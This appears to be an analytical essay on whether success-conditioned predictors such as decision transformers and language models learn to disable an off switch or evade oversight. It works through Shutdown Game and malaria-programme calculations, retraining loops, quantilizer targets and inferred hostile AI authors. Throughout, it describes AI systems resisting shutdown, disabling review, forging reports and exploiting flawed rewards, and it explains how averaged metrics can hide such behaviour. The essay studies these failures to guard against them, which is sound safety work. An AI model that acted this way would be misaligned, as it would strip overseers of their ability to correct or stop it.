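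These models are useful partly because they can get past bottlenecks. In Chen and colleagues' three-room puzzle, every random player who succeeded had picked up the key, so a model conditioned on success learned to get it. The odds rule applies in the same way to an off switch. If developers want a predictor that finds the one unusual step a hard task requires, they need some other way to ensure that the step isn't disabling oversight.

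Small risks of shutdown can also add up to a large one. Suppose the malaria programme has a review every quarter for ten years, and each review has a 10% chance of ending it. The chance of surviving all 40 is 0.9^40, or about 1.5%. A programme that disables the reviews at the start, and otherwise does equally well, is about 68 times as likely to reach the end. If the prior probability of disabling the reviews is 0.1%, the probability that a successful programme disabled them is about 6%. The effect is stronger for long plans than for short ones, even when overseers almost always say yes.

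The overall rate of intervention can also be misleading, because what matters is how often overseers stop the plans that would otherwise succeed. Suppose the supervisor presses the button in only about 1% of games, but nearly always to stop players who exploit a glitch. One player in a hundred uses the glitch, and the supervisor stops 99.9% of them unless they disconnect the button. If players can reach the target score only with the glitch, every successful player used it, and about half of them disconnected the button. In the malaria example, officials might approve 99 proposals out of 100 and refuse only the release of engineered mosquitoes. This oversight would threaten few programmes, but if only the releases work, it would block every plan that could otherwise succeed.

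Lowering a model's *temperature* setting makes it choose its likelier options even more often, so a developer might try this to suppress rare actions. The essay's author suggested it in the discussion, in reply to the worry that a small chance of disconnecting on every turn would add up over a game. It helps only if the model's most likely action is safe. Halving the temperature squares the probabilities and then rescales them to total 100%, which cuts a 0.101% chance of disconnecting to about 0.0001%. But in the last row of the table, where the chance of disconnecting is already 91%, the same change raises it to 99%.

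### When shutdown takes two presses

According to the essay, its result would probably no longer hold if Player 2 needed two successive actions to shut Player 1 down. The essay gives no explanation, but a modified game shows what happens.

Suppose the supervisor makes a first press in 1% of games. The player sees it and can still act. Unless the player disconnects the button, a second press follows 99.9% of the time and ends the game. Nobody in the record disconnects the button before a first press, and 0.1% of players do so after one. In 100,000 recorded games:

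- 99,000 have no first press, and all of these players succeed.
- In the other 1,000, one player disconnects the button and succeeds.
- Of the 999 who leave it connected, 998 get shut down, and one succeeds because the second press never comes.

At the start of a game, the supervisor is rarely a threat to success, so conditioning on success doesn't favor disconnecting the button. After a first press, the supervisor becomes the main obstacle. Only two of the recorded players succeeded from there, and one of them had disconnected the button, so the probability of disconnecting rises to 50%.

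The caveat is therefore right for this version of the game, but the jump in the probability of disconnecting depends on an early warning after which shutdown is nearly certain, not on the number of presses. Suppose each press happened independently with a probability of 10%, so that the supervisor still shut down 1% of games. After the first press, a player who did nothing would still succeed 90% of the time, and the probability of disconnecting would rise only from 0.1% to 0.11%. Unfortunately, many real shutdown procedures do give such a warning, with a notice, a review and then a decision that usually goes as expected. The warning may also change what people do. If 5% of the recorded players disconnected the button after a first press, the predictor would disconnect it 98% of the time.

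The jump also has less effect on a predictor that writes a whole plan than on one that acts step by step. In a sample of complete histories of successful games, only about one in 99,000 contains a player disconnecting the button, because successful games hardly ever contain a first press. But if a decision transformer plays 100,000 new games, the supervisor makes a first press in about 1,000 of them, and the model disconnects the button in about 500, or one game in 200.

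The difference comes from luck, which, as Russo points out, a system can't recreate by copying successful actions. In most of the successful records, the luck was that the supervisor never tried to shut the system down. Real supervisors' decisions aren't conditioned on success, so they may try to. Someone could read thousands of sampled plans, find nothing wrong with any of them, and still deploy a system that resists half of the attempts to shut it down.

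The two versions are the same in text generation, because the language model writes both the supervisors' decisions and the programme's actions. They differ once a program sends the text to tools one step at a time and real people can respond.

The 50% figure is for a predictor that conditions perfectly on success. A real network would have to learn to do this from two games in 100,000, and might learn something else. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a decision transformer as close to conditional imitation and warns that it inherits the gaps in its data. What such a model does after a first press would depend on how it generalises from other situations. It might have learned that successful players ignore the supervisor, or that they act against whatever is about to stop them.

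Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, found conditions under which models of this kind are guaranteed to perform nearly as well as possible. The requested return must be common enough in the data, and the environment must be nearly deterministic, meaning that an action almost always has the same result. If the supervisor always presses the button unless a player disconnects it, the game is fully deterministic, and with enough recorded successes the model will learn the best policy, which is to disconnect the button. If the supervisor presses it only 1% of the time, a player who leaves it alone is already within 1% of the best possible result, so the guarantee is compatible with this harmless policy. Good data and a predictable world therefore make a conditioned predictor more competent,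 including at removing an overseer who would always have stopped it.

### Russo's theorem

The examples so far compare two actions, but Russo proved a general result about how far conditioning on success moves a model away from the behaviour it learned from. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Earlier work had shown that conditioning on success doesn't generally find the best policy. Russo found that it exactly solves a kind of problem already well known in reinforcement learning.

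A *trust-region* problem is to improve a policy as much as possible without moving it too far from the old one. Estimates of the improvement rely on data from the old policy and become less reliable further from it. The designer has to choose how to measure the distance between policies and set a radius, the largest distance allowed.

For success conditioning, the distance is the *chi-squared divergence*. For a single situation, it is

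χ² = sum over actions of old probability × (new probability / old probability − 1)²

It is zero if no probabilities change, and it becomes very large if a rare action becomes much more likely. Doubling an action's probability from 0.1% to 0.2% adds 0.001 to the sum, but raising it from 0.1% to 50% adds 249.

The radius is what Russo calls *action-influence*, which measures how much the choice of action affects the chance of success. For one situation, it equals the variance of the chance of success across actions, with each action weighted by its probability under the old policy, divided by the square of the average chance of success. Action-influence is zero if every action is equally likely to lead to success or if the old policy always chose the same action.

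Russo proved that three quantities are equal in every situation: the chi-squared change in the policy, the action-influence, and the relative improvement in the chance of success from choosing the next action with the new policy. (For the whole problem, the theorem averages over situations, weighted by how often successful attempts pass through them.) The Shutdown Game gives an easy check, again with 0.1% of players disconnecting:

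| | 1% press rate | 99.9% press rate |
|---|---|---|
| Success if disconnected | 100% | 100% |
| Success if left connected | 99% | 0.1% |
| Average chance of success | 99.001% | 0.1999% |
| Standard deviation | 0.0316% | 3.16% |
| Action-influence | about 0.0000001 | about 250 |
| Probability of disconnecting after conditioning | 0.101% | 50% |
| Chi-squared change | about 0.0000001 | about 250 |

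The third quantity also agrees. At the 1% press rate, the chance of success rises from 99.001% to 99.00101%, a relative gain of about 0.0000001. At the 99.9% rate, it rises from about 0.2% to 50.1%, a relative gain of about 250.

### Why "conservative" doesn't mean safe

Russo describes success conditioning as a conservative way to improve a policy. If the conditioning is exact, it can't lower the chance of success, and it changes the policy only as much as the improvement justifies. When the improvement is disappointing, it's because the policy changed too little. In Russo's example, one slot machine pays out 49.5% of the time and another 50.5%. A gambler who picks between them at random wins half the time. Conditioning on success raises this only to 50.005%, while always choosing the better machine would give 50.5%.

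All of these guarantees hold in the game with the 99.9% press rate. Conditioning makes success 250 times as likely, and the policy improves by exactly as much as it changes, but the predictor now disconnects the button half the time. The theorem defines improvement as a higher chance of success, so disconnecting the button counts as an improvement.

In one of Russo's results, a fixed radius in chi-squared divergence strictly limits how likely a rare action can become. If the radius is 0.1, an action that starts at 0.1% can reach at most about 1.1%, and one that starts at 0.001% can reach only about 0.1%. Many other methods measure distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which allows much larger increases for very rare actions.

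But in success conditioning, the data determine the radius, and it is large when success requires a rare action. Suppose disconnecting the button is the only way to succeed, and a fraction δ of players do it. The action-influence is then (1 − δ)/δ, which is 999 if one player in a thousand disconnects the button and 99,999 if one in a hundred thousand does. As the action gets rarer, the radius grows by exactly enough to let the predictor disconnect the button every time. The limit on rare actions is therefore strict when they make little difference to success, but disappears when success depends on them.

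For a given goal, this suggests looking at how much conditioning changed the policy. Russo recommends the same measurement for estimating improvement, because it needs no new trials, only the two models and the successful records. A large change in one situation shows that conditioning has made some unusual action much more likely, but someone would still have to check whether that action is picking up a key or disabling an off switch.

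Averages can hide the problem. In the recorded two-press games, 99.8% of the supervisor's attempts to shut a player down succeeded, but with the conditioned model about half of them fail. The action-influence after a first press is about 250, but only about 0.002% of successful games reach that point, so the average over successful games is about 0.005. Overall success rises from 99.0% to 99.5%. A developer who saw only the average influence and the overall success rate would probably conclude that conditioning had made a small, harmless improvement. To detect the problem, developers have to measure the change in situations where someone has already begun to intervene, and generate more of those situations if the records contain too few.

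## Extreme targets and repeated training on success

The calculations so far assume that some recorded attempts reached the target. Users often ask for more, for example by setting a decision transformer's target above the theoretical maximum or asking a language model how malaria disappeared in eighteen months. If no recorded attempt reached the target, counting the successes gives zero divided by zero. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* calls this an extrapolation request and points out that the training objective does not constrain the model's response. That response depends on how the model generalises.

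### Would the model infer that the button has to go?

In a debate under *Predictive model agents are sort of corrigible*, a commenter proposed a version of the Shutdown Game in which the supervisor might press the button on any turn. The commenter argued that if someone asks for a far higher score than any in the record, a model that generalises well should work out that it needs to disconnect the button.

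In a hypothetical game, a player earns one point per turn and the supervisor presses the button on 1% of turns. Every recorded game ends by turn 100, so no recorded score exceeds 100. As before, 0.1% of players disconnect the button at the start. Among the players who reach 100 points, about 0.27% are disconnectors. Now someone asks the model for 1,000 points in a longer game. A player who leaves the button connected has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting that long (0.99^1000), while a disconnector is certain to. A model that has learned the press rate and the effect of disconnecting would therefore assign a 96% probability to disconnecting, given a score of 1,000.

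The essay's author disagreed, repeating that a helpful action can stay rare after conditioning, but admitted being confused about how models generalise strategies beyond their data and thought that experiments would have to settle part of the question. The commenter answered that success in the example is nearly impossible with the button connected, so disconnecting it becomes fairly likely even if that is rare or absent in the data. People will ask for unprecedented outcomes, by accident or on purpose, and some of those outcomes will more or less require resisting shutdown.

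The commenter is right about the probabilities unless the model gives disconnecting a probability of exactly zero, which neural networks seldom do. It's less clear that a real network would make the inference. *Adjusting the Output of Decision Transformer with Action Gradient* (2025) reports that, in a simple test, decision transformers had limited ability to find better actions than those in their data. Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, found that on a simulated running task several models of this type behaved almost identically whatever target return they were given. If a model ignores its target return, raising the target won't make it more likely to disconnect anything.

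Today's decision transformers are small networks trained only on game records, so their weak extrapolation is poor evidence about what a capable language model would infer from an extreme request. A language model's training text includes discussion of off switches. A commenter on *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* also noted that a model with language skills doesn't need to experience a new situation, because someone can describe it to the model.

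### Selecting for luck

Conditioning on a very high target also encourages gambling. In an example from the Shutdown Game discussion, a player can either take a guaranteed 1 point or a 1% chance of 10 points. The gamble yields only 0.1 points on average, but every player who scored 10 took it. A model conditioned on scoring 10 therefore takes it too, and gets nothing 99% of the time.

Disabling oversight can be a gamble of this kind. Suppose malaria programmes that cooperate with their overseers score between 40 and 70 points. Programmes that try to disable oversight score 100 if they succeed and 0 if overseers catch them, which happens nine times out of ten. A model asked for a programme that scores 60 will return a cooperative one, but if asked for 100 it will return only attempts to disable oversight, even though these average just 10 points. Overseers would still catch nine out of ten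 of the programmes it returns, which is reassuring only if a failed attempt does little damage.

Russo shows that raising the target can help up to a point and then do harm. A gambler chooses at random among 100 slot machines that pay between 0 and 1. Ninety-nine of them are erratic: they average 0.5, but most of their payouts are close to 0 or close to 1. The last machine reliably pays around 0.9. As a baseline, Russo labels each pull a success with a probability equal to its payout, so that a higher chance of success always means a higher average payout. The alternative is to call a pull a success if it pays more than some threshold. Russo's distributions give roughly these results:

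| What counts as success | Pulls that succeed | Reliable machine's share after conditioning |
|---|---|---|
| Random label matching the payout | 50% | 1.8% |
| Payout above 0.8 | 30% | 3% |
| Payout above 0.99 | 7% | 0.2% |

The reliable machine starts with a share of 1%. A threshold of 0.8 selects it more often than the baseline does, because it nearly always pays more than 0.8 and the erratic machines usually don't. But it hardly ever pays more than 0.99, so the highest threshold selects erratic machines and leaves the gambler worse off than choosing at random.

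Russo also gives an exact formula for this trade-off:

gain with threshold / gain with baseline = √(influence with threshold / influence with baseline) × correlation

Both gains are in average payout. Influence is the action-influence defined earlier, which here measures how sharply the success label separates the machines. The correlation is between how good each machine looks under the threshold and how good it really is. Raising the threshold can increase the influence, but eventually the correlation turns negative. Someone who sets a target usually doesn't know the influence or the correlation.

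### Training on successes again and again

One way to get rid of luck is to try the same actions again, since moves that only worked by luck tend to fail the next time. A commenter on the Shutdown Game described training a model on high-scoring random games, letting it play, training it on its own high-scoring games, and repeating. The commenter expected the final model to disconnect the button on its first move, because games in which the button is disconnected are slightly over-represented among the high-scoring ones in every round.

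Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, derive the rule for a single decision. Each round multiplies the odds by the same likelihood ratio, so after k rounds

odds of D = prior odds of D × [P(S | D) / P(S | not D)]^k

With the original 1% press rate per game, the ratio is 1/0.99. A habit that starts at 0.1% grows like this:

| Rounds of retraining | Probability of disconnecting |
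|---|---|
| 1 | 0.101% |
| 100 | 0.27% |
| 300 | 2% |
| 500 | 13% |
| 690 | just over 50% |
| 1,000 | 96% |

The figures for 100 and 1,000 rounds match those for 100 and 1,000 points above because each extra round multiplies the odds by 1/0.99, as does each extra turn survived.

Starting with a rare habit gives much less protection here than it does with a single round. If only one player in a million disconnected the button at the start, instead of one in a thousand, the probability of disconnecting it would pass one half after about 1,375 rounds, which is only twice as many. If the supervisor presses the button in half of all games, ten rounds raise the probability from 0.1% to 50%.

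Repeated training can also help the overseers. In the malaria example where they catch half of the attempts to disable oversight, the ratio is 0.75, and ten rounds reduce such attempts from 0.1% of plans to less than 0.006%. But this ratio is an average over all methods of disabling oversight. If overseers rarely catch one method, its ratio is above 1, and it becomes more common with each round while the methods they usually catch die out.

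The formula assumes unlimited data. In a batch of 1,000 successful games, there is a 37% chance that no player disconnected the button, and a model trained on that batch might stop disconnecting it altogether. Russo lists the convergence of repeated conditioning as an open question for a related reason, which is that nothing forces the model to explore, so it could get stuck on a poor policy. Douglas and colleagues do prove convergence to an optimal policy, but their proof assumes exact conditioning, a finite game, and an initial policy that gives every action some probability.

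Russo shows how close this procedure is to ordinary reinforcement learning. Someone collects successful records from the current model, takes some number of training steps towards imitating them, and then collects new records. If they collect new records after every step, the procedure becomes REINFORCE, a standard *policy gradient* algorithm, which adjusts a model in the direction that raises its expected reward fastest. The identity behind this is short:

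−(gradient of the imitation loss) = (gradient of the success rate) / (success rate)

The two gradients point in the same direction, and dividing by the success rate changes only the step size. With many steps between collections, the model instead moves towards a fixed target, the old policy conditioned on success.

A developer can therefore end up maximising reward without writing that down as the objective. The model is then no longer a predictor in the sense used here, because its training has favoured outputs for their effects. Russo's examples of training on successful outputs include a step in the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model.

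### What retraining repairs

Developers retrain a model on its own actions because this makes the model more competent. Douglas and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to reducing two flaws that even a perfect predictor has when someone uses it as an agent.

They call one of them **auto-suggestive delusion**, following earlier work by Ortega and colleagues. An expert trader with private information buys only when a stock is about to rise and sells only when it is about to fall, so every recorded trade makes a profit. A model trained on this record, without the private information, buys or sells at random but still predicts a profit. It treats its own purchase as evidence that the stock will rise, which was a sound inference when the expert was buying. Similarly, a language model that guesses a paper's author is called Maxwell may then treat its guess as evidence and repeat the name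 with confidence.

This mistake could matter for oversight. Engineers in the records might disconnect a safety system only after a phone call authorising it, but the calls might not be recorded. A model that disconnects the system without a call may then predict later events as if someone had authorised it.

Douglas and colleagues tested the flaw with a padlock that has 15 binary switches. Ten switches had the same correct setting in every game and the other five varied. A small transformer learned from experts who knew the whole code, so it could learn the ten but had to guess the five. Fine-tuning it on its own attempts, labelled as successes or failures, made it much better at recognising that it hadn't opened the lock. The error in its predictions of whether the lock would open fell from 1.39 to 0.18 on their measure, but its accuracy at opening the lock rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%.

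The other flaw is **predictor-policy incoherence**, in which a model chooses its current action as if a less competent player were going to choose the later ones. Douglas and colleagues illustrate it with a game in which the player chooses a diamond or a heart on each of three moves. Three diamonds always win. Starting with a heart wins half the time, whatever follows, and every other sequence loses. Random players who start with a diamond usually choose a heart later and lose, so only a third of the winners started with a diamond. A model of these players, conditioned on winning, therefore starts with a heart two-thirds of the time. Yet if it started with a diamond, it would choose diamonds on the other two moves and always win.

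Retraining corrects this quickly. After one round of conditioning, the model starts with a diamond a third of the time and never wastes it. Over the next three rounds, that share rises to a half, two-thirds and four-fifths. The odds of starting with a diamond first halve, from 1:1 to 1:2, and then double in every later round. The constant-ratio rule holds for a single decision, but in a longer plan the ratio changes as the model gets better at the later steps.

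The same reversal could happen with a difficult method of disabling oversight. If the method takes ten correct steps and most people who try it make a mistake, starting it is a sign of failure, and conditioning on success makes it rarer. Once the model can reliably complete the remaining steps, starting it becomes a sign of success. A test after the first round would show that the model avoids this method, but that result could be out of date a few rounds later.

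In a second experiment, Douglas and colleagues trained a decision transformer on all 255,168 possible games of noughts and crosses, conditioned it on winning, and had it play a random opponent. Counting a draw as half a win, it scored 0.71 when it moved first. Two rounds of fine-tuning on its own games raised this to 0.82 and then 0.83. When it moved second, its score rose from 0.62 to 0.68, although none of the fine-tuning games had it moving second. Their measure of incoherence didn't fall steadily, and their theory predicts a fall only in the limit. The experiments support the claim that retraining improves play, but none included an off switch.

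Douglas and colleagues suggest that developers might sometimes want to keep these flaws by choosing training data that leaves a model mistaken about what it can control or which long sequences of actions it could complete. This safeguard is fragile because routine fine-tuning on the model's own actions removes it. A model with false beliefs about its influence is also hard to trust near a real off switch.

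### When a high target means "maximise"

Retraining isn't the only way to make a conditioned model more competent. Yang and Zhang's system, Q-ALIGN DT, makes a decision transformer respond properly to the return it is asked for. It adds a second network, the *critic*, which estimates how much return each action will bring. During training, the system compares the model's actions under slightly different targets and penalises it whenever a higher target leads to an action that the critic estimates to be worse. ("Alignment" in the system's name refers to the match between requested and actual returns.)

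On nine simulated walking, hopping and running tasks, the average gap between requested and achieved scores fell from 21 points with an ordinary decision transformer to 9. The average score at high targets rose from 76 to 95. On the running task where targets had little effect on earlier models, higher targets produced faster running and lower targets produced more cautious movement.

Yang and Zhang also prove that as the target grows without limit, the model chooses the action with the highest estimated value, provided the data include every action. With a suitably trained critic, the model approaches the best policy possible using only actions found in the data.

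In the Shutdown Game, such a model would disconnect the button every time, while an ordinary conditioned predictor does so in 0.101% of games. With a 1% press rate, disconnecting is worth 1 and leaving the button alone is worth 0.99, and at a high enough target only the ranking matters. The base distribution still determines which actions are available, but an action that one player in a thousand took counts as much as one that everybody took. In this case, gains in competence therefore erode the protection of the base distribution, even without retraining the model on its own games.

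Better control also improves safety, because a user who asks for a moderate score is more likely to get moderate behaviour. Lowering the target doesn't change the behaviour of a model that ignores it.

### Asking for less

Setting modest targets is the obvious remedy. *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* discusses three ways of favouring high rewards and prefers setting the target at a percentile of past scores, which makes the model a quantilizer. Its greatest concern is with weighting each outcome by the exponential of its reward, because a very high reward can then outweigh a very low base probability. It shows that this weighting is equivalent to maximising reward with a penalty for moving away from the base distribution, a common way to fine-tune language models.

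An example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows what a percentile target can do. A generator has three possible outputs with base probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but a flawed reward scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the rare output comes out on top. A maximiser always chooses it. Sampling from the best-scoring part of the base distribution gives these results:

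| Part of the distribution kept | Share of the rare output | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 2% | 0.74 |
| Top 50% | 4% | 0.88 |
| Top 10% | 20% | 0.80 |
| Top 2% | 100% | 0.40 |

Moderate selection works better here than either imitation or maximisation. But the rare output still becomes more common at every step, because the reward for it is too high. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of how AI systems exploit flawed rewards, reaches the same conclusion, that optimising less strongly doesn't fix an unreliable reward signal.

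Percentile targets don't remove the effect of luck either. *The Cross-Entropy Method Optimizes for Quantiles* (Goschin, Weinstein and Littman, 2013) studies a search method that repeatedly concentrates on the top-scoring percentage of its candidates. When scores are noisy, the method finds the candidates with the best score at some high percentile, rather than those with the best average score. In Russo's slot-machine example, keeping the top 30% of pulls helps the gambler, but keeping the top 5% does harm.

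Performance suffers most on the goals that people most want help with. If one plan in a million in the base distribution would eradicate malaria, a sample from the top tenth succeeds at most once in 100,000 tries. Getting a plan that usually works means keeping only the top millionth, but this can make rare actions up to a million times more likely, so the cap on that increase offers no protection. *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* predicts that models imitating human records can't do much better than the best humans, and describes this as a large drawback.

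The limit on how much selection can favour a plan weakens when a long plan is chosen one step at a time. Choosing one whole plan from the top tenth makes any plan at most 10 times as likely as it was under the base distribution. If the malaria programme instead makes 40 quarterly decisions and chooses each from the top tenth, the factor for the whole sequence can reach 10^40. According to MIRI's summary of Taylor's paper, ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions and gives an algorithm that finds the policy in a reasonable amount of time, so computation isn't the main difficulty. Developers still need a base distribution over whole courses of action that they are willing to trust.

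MIRI's summary also discusses whether a system with a modest target might build a maximiser to reach it. A quantilizer avoids this if handing the task to a maximiser is very unlikely under the base distribution. That assumption was safer in 2015 than it is now, when people routinely delegate work to AI agents.

### How fast would a bad strategy spread?

A model can keep learning from its own attempts while aiming for a modest target, such as the top 5% of past scores. *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* expresses the hope that new exploits would then spread slowly enough for people to notice and penalise them. If only one game in 10,000 uses an exploit, it is at most one of the 500 games in the top 5%, and a model that always used the exploit would predict the other 499 very badly.

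A commenter thought the change could be immediate. Someone who has seen scores of around 100 and then sees a score of 10,000 learns that they were wrong about how scores are distributed, and a capable model might likewise revise its idea of the top 5% after a single game. The author replied that an online decision transformer doesn't work this way. A separate procedure computes the target from the scores of stored past games, and the model learns to act as it did in games that reached the target.

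The author's reply is convincing for that design, but "slowly" may mean only a few rounds. If the model imitates its top 500 games exactly, the next 10,000 games contain about 20 exploits. All 20 are in the new top 500, so the following batch contains about 400. The batch after that contains about 8,000, enough to fill the top 500. Each round multiplies the exploit's share by 20, the most that a top-5% target allows. Keeping old games in storage would slow this.

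The essay also suggests always drawing a fixed share of the training data, such as half, from the original human records. If the target is a percentile of the combined data, this slows the exploit's spread but doesn't stop it. The exploit's share grows tenfold per round instead of twentyfold, and it still fills the top 500 by the third batch because the human games drop out of the top 5%. Reserving half of the *imitated* games for human games would work better, because it would keep the exploit's share below half.

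At a 1% press rate, disconnecting the button would spread far more slowly than this because it barely improves a player's score. It would also be harder to notice.

The 2022 essay proposes experiments that would replace much of this arithmetic with evidence. In one, researchers would train models on human demonstrations of good behaviour in small gridworlds, confirm that they behave well, then let them learn from their own attempts and record which bad behaviours appear and how suddenly. Another would test whether such a model discovers a known exploit for unlimited points in the Atari game Q*bert. A third would repeat a text-summarising experiment in which hard optimisation against a fixed reward model produced summaries that people disliked, to see whether a percentile target delays the failure. A commenter suggested adding artificial exploits to the dungeon game NetHack. The off-switch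 warehouse described earlier would suit the first experiment well, with demonstrators who know what the button does and leave it alone.

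## Whose plans the model predicts

Most of the calculations so far started by assuming that 0.1% of plans disable oversight. For a real predictor, that share depends largely on who the model infers wrote or carried out the plan. Turner objected that an argument about dangerous plans has to state a distribution over plans. For a predictor, much of that distribution comes from the people and AI systems in its training data.

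Suppose the malaria report has reached the programme's third year, and officials want to suspend the programme. If the model is predicting a careful human team, the likely continuation is hearings, concessions and perhaps a six-month pause, the usual responses of such a team. If it is predicting AI systems, it draws on what its training text says about them, including in fiction. Software around the model can also leave authors out by listing possible responses and using the model to estimate how likely the programme is to succeed with each. That calculation doesn't depend on anyone's habits, so each response starts with whatever probability the list gives it.

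The table uses invented starting shares and assumes, as in an earlier example, that disabling oversight makes success 1.5 times as likely.

| Source of the plan | Share that disables oversight | Share after conditioning on success |
|---|---|---|
| Careful human teams | 0.1% | 0.15% |
| AI systems | 2% | 3% |
| No author: ten listed responses, weighted equally | 10% | 14% |

Leaving out the author gives the worst result here because each of the ten responses gets a tenth of the weight, even one that no health ministry would consider. A developer could weight the responses by how often human teams choose them, but that means predicting human teams again.

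The person who writes a plan may not be the one who carries it out. A human historian could write an accurate account of a programme in which AI systems locked the officials out. In the malaria query, AI systems run the programme day to day, so specifying a human author wouldn't be enough to get human behaviour.

### What models learn about AI systems

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe the first phase of a language model's training as learning to simulate the characters in its data, including real people, fictional characters, and real and fictional AI systems. In their view, later training refines one of these characters, the Assistant. In an example that shows the influence of fiction, they started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about not revealing a secret goal, and the model supplied the goal of making paperclips, a stock example from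 stories of AI takeover. They find it very implausible that later training encouraged this goal.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, measured how much such text matters. They compared four 6.9-billion-parameter models that differed mainly in what their training text said about AI. Before giving the models any assistant training, they told each one that it was an AI assistant and asked it to choose between two actions. The worse action always had some practical advantage, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown.

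The model trained on ordinary web text chose the worse action 45% of the time. Removing most discussion of AI from the training text lowered this to 31%. Keeping that discussion but adding synthetic documents about AI systems that behave well lowered it to 9%, although they made up only about 1% of the text. These documents covered situations like those in the questions, but the effect was similar on questions without matching documents, where the corresponding rates were 40%, 22% and 6%. Adding stories of badly behaved AI raised the rate from 45% to 51% on the matched questions and had no effect on the others.

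This is unusually direct evidence, because the models were close to pure predictors. Tice and colleagues measured what they call the *alignment prior*, the distribution of good and bad behaviour a model draws from when asked to act as a particular character. But the percentages don't measure how often a model would write a shutdown-avoiding plan. Guessing would give 50% on a question with two options, and a model writing freely might never produce the worse one. The models were also small. Still, the experiment shows that developers can substantially change the base distribution for AI characters by choosing the training text.

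### When success points to an AI author

A model may predict an AI's output even when the query never mentions AI. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an exceptionally strong game of chess. In 1990 the players would almost certainly have been people, but by 2022 a sufficiently strong game had to involve a computer. As AI systems improve, an impressive result is more likely to have come from one of them. Some of those systems may be hostile to oversight, and a model that infers such an author will predict what that author would write.

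Hubinger and colleagues saw a hint of this in GPT-3.5. When they asked the model who had written an article it had just generated about the future of AI, it answered "an AI writer". When they asked before the article began, it gave a person's name, Sophia. They caution that the model's fine-tuning may have biased it towards describing itself as an AI.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose that before conditioning on any result, a predictor estimates that human teams run 98.9% of malaria projects, AI systems that accept oversight run 1%, and AI systems hostile to oversight run 0.1%. To separate this effect from the benefits of disabling oversight, assume both kinds of AI are equally likely to succeed.

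| Reported result | Chance for a human team | Chance for either kind of AI | Human share of successes | Cooperative AI share | Hostile AI share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs reach clinics on time | 50% | 80% | 98.3% | 1.6% | 0.16% |
| Malaria gone in ten years | 0.1% | 20% | 31% | 63% | 6% |
| Malaria gone in eighteen months | 0.0001% | 5% | 0.2% | 91% | 9% |

Conditioning on success raises the share of hostile AI from 0.1% to 9%. These systems succeed more often because they are more capable than the human teams that make up most of the base distribution, not because they are hostile. In the Shutdown Game, making the game harder didn't increase the share of players who disconnected the button when those players were no better at the game than the others. If the players most likely to disconnect it are also the best players, difficulty alone can greatly increase that share.

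In this example, the hostile share can't rise above one in eleven, because there are ten cooperative AI systems for every hostile one and both kinds succeed equally often. The prevalence of hostility among capable AI systems therefore matters more than the number of AI systems. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a model can assign some probability to a malign superintelligence without having seen one. It only needs to represent the possibility, as people can. They also admit that this makes the method least useful where it is most needed, because predicting the future is safe only if misaligned AI was unlikely to exist there anyway.

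The report could also be false. If a hostile AI were certain to forge it, forgeries would make up 25% of the ten-year reports and 67% of the eighteen-month ones. That is a strong assumption, since the AI would have to know which report someone would ask about and want to fake it. If the AI forged it only one time in a thousand, forgeries would make up about 0.2% of the eighteen-month reports.

### Asking for human authors

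Hubinger and colleagues recommend, in general terms, trying to predict the most useful human outputs. Saying in the prompt that people did the work is one way to attempt this, but it gives the model only a byline, which an AI system can also write. If cooperative AI systems always identify themselves and hostile ones always claim to be human, a human byline rules out only the cooperative systems. The hostile share then stays at 0.16% for the modest request about clinics, but rises from 6% to 17% for the ten-year result and from 9% to 98% for the eighteen-month result. Even a check that exposed 99% of false bylines would leave the hostile share at about a third for the eighteen-month result.

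Specifying a human author therefore works well for results that people could plausibly achieve, but it can backfire for results they almost never achieve.

Hubinger and colleagues also consider removing every AI-written document from the training data, so that the model learns never to predict one. If any remain, the model may learn a different rule. Even if none remain, developers have little control over which rule the model learns. The most serious objection is that an AI system could persuade people to write text that serves its goals, and that text would have a human author.

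### Asking for a world with less AI

Another remedy is to specify events that make powerful AI less likely. Suggested events include a disaster that destroys chip factories, a long slump in AI research, and a nuclear war that leaves enough safety researchers alive to continue their work. These events only have to be plausible under the model, not desirable. A query can also cover a shorter period, which leaves less time to build such a system but makes an ambitious result harder for people to achieve.

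All these versions become unreliable when the prompt is too improbable, as Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge, because no story about future chip factories can rule out a superintelligent AI that already exists in secret. Suppose the model assigns such an AI a probability of one in a thousand, and the AI could fake whatever the prompt reports. A prompt less likely than one in a thousand will then lead the model to predict the AI's output more often than not. The threshold depends on the model's probabilities, which may differ from the user's. A user might consider a nuclear war fairly likely while the model, which represents international politics more accurately, assigns it a probability near zero.

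Training only on older text lowers the floor, because the model then has to estimate the probability that a secret superintelligence existed at some earlier date. For *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 7.24 billion parameters on English text from 1700 to 1913, and stripped out library stamps, web addresses and other modern additions. Removing all later text is difficult. They report that an earlier model, supposedly limited to text from before 1931, correctly names the US president in 1936. Their own model answered 43% of an easy set of science questions correctly, compared with 77% for a smaller model trained on text up to 2025.

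A cut-off of 1913 is much earlier than this purpose requires. A cut-off just before AI-written text became common would reduce the model's ability far less, but its knowledge would become more out of date every year. If developers instead train on everything and ask about an invented past, the prompt will contradict the training data, and the model may treat it as fiction or manipulation.

Users could also accept that the model will predict an AI's plans and try to make that AI a safe one, for example by specifying in the prompt that every major laboratory had adopted a particular training method. This requires knowing which method is safe, and someone who knew that could build the safe AI directly. Hubinger and colleagues think this approach is more useful as a fallback for prompts that fail to exclude AI.

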